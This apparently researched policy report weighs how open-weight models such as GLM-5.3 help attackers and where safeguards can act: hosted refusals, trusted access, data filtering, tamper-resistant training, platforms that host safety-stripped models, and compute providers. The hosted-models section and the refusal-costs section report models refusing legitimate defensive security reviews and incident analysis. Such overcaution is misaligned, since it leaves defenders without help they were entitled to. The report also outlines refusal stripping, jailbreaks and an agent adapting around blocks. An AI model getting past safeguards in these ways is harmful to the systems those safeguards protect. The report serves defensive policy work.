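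The training company Hack The Box ran a hacking contest with 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. This could mean that AI helps novices more than experts, but part of the narrowing was unavoidable because the best human teams had few challenges left to solve. The top human team completed all 36, and the top AI team completed 32. Hack The Box also found that elite AI teams worked three to four times faster, so experts gained speed where they couldn't solve many more challenges. Teams chose whether to use AI, so differences in skill or effort may explain some of the gap.

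There is less evidence about novices using open-weight models that do not refuse requests. The 2026 study *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* followed one beginner and, like RAND, found that AI helped with getting started, but one case is too few to support a general claim. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged that open-weight models were speeding up expert users' work but could not yet run a fully automated campaign on request.

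Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 with one human expert fits that judgement. By Blanco's account, the model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine in one day, with less than an hour of the expert's attention. It then combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Nobody repeated the test with a novice. Anthropic has also found that the most dangerous attackers differ from others in the software they build around a model, which lets the model carry out several stages of an attack with little supervision. Experts are more likely to be able to build that software, though ready-made agents are reducing their advantage.

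### The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release

GLM-5.3 had been out for only about 40 days when Lambert observed on 6 October that little had visibly changed since its release. Axios dated Z.ai's announcement to 14 August, and the release came after a two-week delay.

An attack can be publicly linked to GLM-5.3 only if the victim discovers it, someone discloses it, and investigators identify the model. Suppose victims discover half of serious attacks within 40 days, the public hears about 30% of those, and investigators identify the model in 5% of those public cases. With these invented figures, each attack has a 0.75% chance of being publicly linked to GLM-5.3. After twenty serious attacks, there would still be an 86% chance of seeing no public link. The lack of a link would become surprising, with a chance below 5%, only after about 400 attacks.

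The real delay could be shorter or longer, and nobody seems to have measured it. Even companies with full records can be slow to publish. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 report included misuse from December 2025.

The lack of reports is much stronger evidence against an immediate wave of obvious disasters than against quiet intrusions by thieves and spies using GLM-5.3. People would notice hospitals or banks failing across a country even if investigators couldn't identify the model. The lack of reports also doesn't refute Fasano and colleagues, who warned about the capabilities available to attackers, which can increase before anyone uses them.

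### More flaws, and more exploited ones

Counts of exploited flaws avoid part of this problem, because analysts can record that attackers used a flaw without knowing which model helped them. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 publicly recorded software flaws in 2026 up to 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

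AI has so far mainly helped people find flaws, a VulnCheck researcher said in July (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But if the share of recorded flaws used in attacks has held steady at 1.4%, attackers have also roughly doubled the number of different flaws they use, from about 670 of those recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026.

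That estimate is rough. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the published total even if attackers' behaviour stays the same. Catalogues also record the date someone listed a flaw as exploited, which may be long after the first attack.

Google's much stricter count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 between January and August 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The monthly average increased by about two-thirds. Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws that were already public, and thinks AI may be helping them compare software before and after a fix. GLM-5.3 cannot explain the increase, because its weights became available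 only at the end of that period. Closed models, earlier open-weight models and causes unrelated to AI could all have contributed.

Catalogues can miss attacks. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records system, and attackers began exploiting five newly published flaws within 24 hours. As of 4 December, the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed none of OpenEMR's flaws (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, from only 12 internet addresses. A count of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how many attackers there are or how many victims they reach.

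Some of the damage may not involve attackers. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, list November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, and say these suggest that hurried repairs are breaking systems.

To connect these totals with particular models, Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat researchers build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. Developers could contribute records from hosted models, but not from private copies.

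## Where safeguards can act, and what each placement protects

No trial has yet measured how much each kind of model helps attackers, but developers and governments still have to decide where to put safeguards. They can act on hosted models, on weights before publication, on sites that share modified copies, on companies that rent out computing power, or on the systems under attack. Banning a hosted account does not stop an attacker who has a private copy of a model. Strong network defences make a break-in harder regardless of which model the attacker uses.

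### Hosted closed models

Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans affect anyone whose requests reach the hosted model, including customers of a wrapper and people using a stolen account. These safeguards held against the simple techniques that Anthropic tried on Claude, and several commercial models refused to help the operator in Taiwan who ended up using stripped models. But safeguards barely hindered the hacker whose 1,000 sessions drew ten flags. That hacker claimed to be doing authorised testing, and Uren argues that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent.

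Developers' safeguard plans focus on less skilled attackers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically plan to add safeguards once a model could help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or could complete a whole attack by itself. The plans generally don't set thresholds for what highly skilled, well-funded groups might do with a model.

Screening requests by their content can block many more defenders than attackers. As an invented example, suppose a classifier checks 10,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. If it blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the rest, it stops 90 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones, so about 85% of the blocked requests are legitimate.

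### Trusted access

Trusted access reduces this problem by checking the user as well as the request. OpenAI introduced its scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. It later began expanding the scheme to thousands of verified defenders and hundreds of teams that protect critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibits even verified users from stealing data, creating or spreading malware, or testing systems without permission.

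OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* gives an example of how verifying users changes the help they can get with a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit and offered defensive help, such as a scanner for affected versions of React. The version for verified users built a vulnerable demonstration system and an exploit for it.

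In the invented example, if 80% of the legitimate requests came from verified users and the developer exempted those users from screening, the number wrongly blocked would fall from 495 to 99. If attackers sent 5% of their requests through verified accounts, the classifier would still stop about 86 of the 100 malicious ones. However, the five exempt requests could do more harm than ordinary ones because they would reach a model that refuses less. The scheme therefore depends on how hard it is to fake an identity or steal a verified account, and some Chinese-linked groups already use tools that get through sign-up checks.

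Anthropic also requires organisations to register before they can use its most cyber-capable models. Checks like these burden people who can't easily prove they are defenders, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, and anyone who needs help before the model's developer has approved them.

### What refusals cost defenders

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the closed models Claude Opus and Fable refused to help analyse the attack, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The security team instead used GLM-5.2, which helped it reconstruct the order of events, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

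GLM-5.2 helped investigate the intrusion, but staff contained it with conventional steps. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt compromised machines and replaced credentials. The company does not report that the refusals delayed those repairs.

Running the model privately also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's own systems. Trusted access to a closed model would have solved the problem of refusals, but the data would still have left those systems. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

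Refusals can obstruct routine work too. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes asking Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to review the security of an open-source agent that Ng's team had released. One stopped early and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng says several security officers have complained of similar refusals.

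In an earlier letter, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng compared AI models to hammers, arguing that safety depends more on how people use a tool than on how it is made. Ng still wanted models to refuse clearly criminal requests. The comparison works less well for an agent that can carry out much of an intrusion on its own. Ng also has an interest in open models, promoting them and publishing software that runs them. But the refusals did happen, and they affected people examining their own code and attack records.

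These cases don't show how often refusals block defenders or how much damage follows. Hugging Face had the hardware to run a large open-weight model. Refusals probably do the most harm to organisations that have neither such hardware nor approved access.

### Filtering the training data

Most protections stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, so the developer has to act earlier. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews the options and rates filtering the training data and giving auditors full access to the model as two of the most important, though it describes these ratings as best guesses.

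In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to put harmless documents back in the final stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

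The filtered models did no better than guessing on one set of questions about biological threats, and their general knowledge did not noticeably decline. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose protections were added after initial training.

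The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost around $70 at $2 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who got that far could easily afford to continue, but they think finding good training material would be harder. Theirs came from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

Filtering failed when the researchers gave a model a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, stopped models from using the passage. But no combination of protections withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.

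AISI staff took part in this research, so the institute's high opinion of filtering is based partly on its own work. The models were also small, weak for their size and tested only with multiple-choice questions. A stronger attack might have recovered more.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. Much of hacking depends on ordinary programming skill rather than on rare facts of this kind. A model that can work out why a program crashes has much of the skill needed to make one crash on purpose, so a developer that removed everything useful for hacking would probably ruin the model's programming ability.

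Models also learn to hack through practice. Z.ai deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws, and the model's skill at building exploits then grew more than the company had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Filtering documents would not have prevented the model from learning this way.

An attacker can often supply the hacking knowledge a model lacks. A flaw discovered after a model's training can't be in its training data, so attackers who want to exploit new flaws already have to give the model the details, as the researchers did in the Firefox experiment. A biologist might also find the right papers, but could not check the model's advice as quickly as a hacker can run a program.

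A developer worried about cyberattacks might do better to leave tasks that reward breaking into systems out of a model's training. Attackers would then find it harder to get that skill from the model. Defenders would lose it too, though, and a rival developer could still train for it.

Filtering might be more useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could leave sensitive knowledge out of the model and store it in a database that only trusted users can consult. An attacker who jailbroke the model would then be using one that lacked the knowledge.

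### Tamper-resistant training and audits

Tamper-resistant training tries to make protections survive later changes to a model. It could hinder both attackers who strip refusals and those who add attack skills, but it doesn't yet work well. UK AISI says people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so even a well-meaning user could remove it by accident.

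Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that researchers have also criticised such methods for weakening useful abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and says there is little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models.

An audit can stop a developer from unknowingly publishing a dangerous model, though it doesn't make the model itself safer. Auditors with full access can retrain the model as an attacker might and measure the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it. The developer then decides whether to publish the weights, delay their release or keep them private, and commercial pressure may affect that decision.

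### Z.ai's two-week delay

Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service during the two weeks before the company published the model's weights. Z.ai restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also said it had added safeguards against malicious requests.

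Those safeguards did little once the weights were public, judging by how often Anthropic's simple techniques got past them. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or modified the model after release.

The delay could have done more good by giving people time to repair software. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. But the company had found the listed flaws before the delay began, and two weeks is a short time to repair software and get the new versions to users.

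GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, so the two-week delay extended defenders' head start by only about a tenth. A longer staged release would also have given Z.ai more time to watch for misuse before giving up control, which UK AISI sees as one benefit of the approach. Developers often need months to uncover and investigate an attack, so two weeks leave little time for this. But a longer wait would have reduced Z.ai's lead over other open-weight developers and left defenders without a private model for longer.

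### Platforms that share modified models

Hosting platforms can affect attackers who want to obtain a stripped or specialised model rather than make one. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The figure doesn't measure how capable these models were or how many people used them for attacks.

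Hugging Face's rules ban models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October, the platform removed a safety-stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive cyber use. Other models with similar descriptions remained, and the company did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

People who make stripped models reply that a model's lack of refusals is not evidence of malicious purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports him as saying that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The Hugging Face incident lends some support to this reply, because defenders also sometimes need a model that will read attack code without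 refusing.

The security expert Alan Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws, but objects to offering them to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Arditi, whose work helped explain how refusals can be removed, is torn and wants researchers to look for a middle course between full developer control and almost no restrictions.

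A rule based on a model's stated purpose is easy to evade. The creator of the deleted GLM-5.3 version still had another stripped version on the site with a less explicit description, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A rule against all stripped models would be harder to evade, but it would also remove the ones researchers and defenders use.

Removal would mainly inconvenience people who can't strip a model themselves. A group with a few thousand dollars and the right skills could still modify the original GLM-5.3, and people who already have the removed model could share it elsewhere. UK AISI still thinks stopping downloads can slow the spread of a dangerous model. Tools that trace which model a copy came from could help platforms recognise a removed model that is uploaded again under a new name, but platforms would have to adopt them, and people can get around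 them with some effort.

### Companies that supply computing power

An attacker who wants to run a model as large as GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, and most will have to rent it. Companies that rent out processors could check customers' identities, and those that run open-weight models as a service could also screen requests. These measures would most affect attackers who use large private models, but would not stop someone from running a small specialised model on a workstation.

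Screening by companies that host open-weight models does not yet look reliable. No provider's safeguards interrupted the Firefox experiment, although the researchers had described their work as a security exercise. A company that only rents out machines would have to inspect its customers' private work to do similar screening, which would remove the privacy that Hugging Face valued when it analysed the attack against it. Checking customers' identities would be less intrusive.

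Some attackers would turn to criminal hosts, which police could try to shut down. Evidence from other criminal services suggests that shutdowns would disrupt attackers only temporarily. Uren describes several kinds of malware that returned after police action, one within three months and others within about six. Criminals still lost time rebuilding, and some sellers became more careful about whom they dealt with. A service that runs large models might take longer to replace, because its owner would need new processors as well as new servers.

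### Proposals to regulate open-weight releases

Developers and governments have no common standard for when a model is too dangerous to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares policies in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and finds that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries. It proposes several levels of openness, with a rigorous assessment of each model's risks determining which level applies.

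In the United States, the administration proposed compulsory vetting of new models in May 2026, and by August it appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models specifically, according to Axios. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. It calls for Congress to make such reviews permanent and compulsory. It also acknowledges that some of the most disturbing incidents have involved closed models, so a rule that covered only open models would miss part of the problem.

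Britain has contributed mainly technical work. UK AISI lists keeping high-risk models closed as one option, and it has published an example checklist that developers can use to describe how they manage the risks of an open release. The checklist makes gaps easier to see, but it can't make a developer delay or cancel a release.

American or British rules on release would not directly bind Z.ai or Moonshot, whose models are among the most capable that attackers can download. The United States could press American platforms to remove those models, but people could still download them elsewhere. Defenders would be more likely than criminals to obey a ban on using them.

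The evidence needed to set a threshold is also incomplete. In 2024, *Public Safety*, from the US agency NTIA, called for more research on how the risk of jailbreaking future closed models differs from that of extending what open models can do. It was discussing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the same gap remains in cybersecurity.

### Defending the targets

Better security on the targeted systems works against every route, including attacks without AI. The victims' settings stopped the agent that Unit 42 observed. A single barrier may not be enough, though, because the agent in the telecom attack adapted when security software blocked it.

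The intrusion at Hugging Face shows how quickly a defender may have to react. The intruder entered through two weaknesses in how the company processed uploaded datasets, then spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. A system that used language models to sort security alerts exposed the attack. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches an employee within minutes, any day of the week.

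The Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations in June 2026 to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to put basic protections in place and use AI in their defences. This leaves the work of defence to organisations that had no part in creating the risk, and a small hospital will find that work much harder than a bank will.

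AI developers can cover some of the cost. OpenAI has promised $10 million in credits for teams that work on open-source software and critical infrastructure. But someone still has to repair each flaw and persuade users to install the update before attackers can use the published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw.

### How the four answers rank these controls

People's views on which factor matters most to attackers lead them to different priorities.

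| View | First priority | Second priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability decides | Safeguards on hosted closed models | Audits of open-weight models close to the frontier | Removal of stripped copies from platforms |
| A private model frees the attacker | Decisions before weights are published | Checks by companies that supply computing power | Stronger refusals on closed models |
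| Narrow training adds skill | Limits on training data and practice tasks for attacks | Rules for platforms that share specialised models | Checks on renting large numbers of processors |
| Other things limit attackers | Defence of the targets | Police action against criminal services | Restrictions on publishing models |

People who hold these views don't always draw the policy conclusion that seems to follow. Saxe, for example, regards private models as the greater danger but still wants defenders to have wider access to closed ones, which makes sense if nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks the lack of serious attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 weakens the case for banning open models. That view fits the bottom row of the table.

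Target defence is useful under all four views, but the value of the other controls changes as models improve. If open-weight models caught up completely with closed ones, safeguards on closed models would give little protection against people who can run an open-weight model privately.

### How much time closed-model safeguards can buy

Effective safeguards on a closed model can keep its newest abilities from attackers until open-weight models catch up. In July, AISI put this lag at four to seven months, and it describes the lag as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to prepare. If a closed model gains a new ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in June, safeguards can delay attackers' access by up to five months, or by only two if a reliable jailbreak spreads in March.

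The value of that time depends on how quickly defenders repair their systems. Suppose they fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months (an invented rate). A five-month delay would leave about 18% still vulnerable, while a two-week delay would leave 84%. Adding two weeks to the five months would reduce the 18% to about 15%, which is useful but matters much less than the original five months.

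Each time closed models gain an ability that open-weight models lack, safeguards can limit its misuse until attackers can download a model that has it. After that, refusals on closed models still hinder people who can't run the open-weight model, and monitoring can still catch careless attackers. Developers then have a stronger case for relaxing refusals for verified defenders and reserving the strictest ones for tasks that no downloadable model can yet do.
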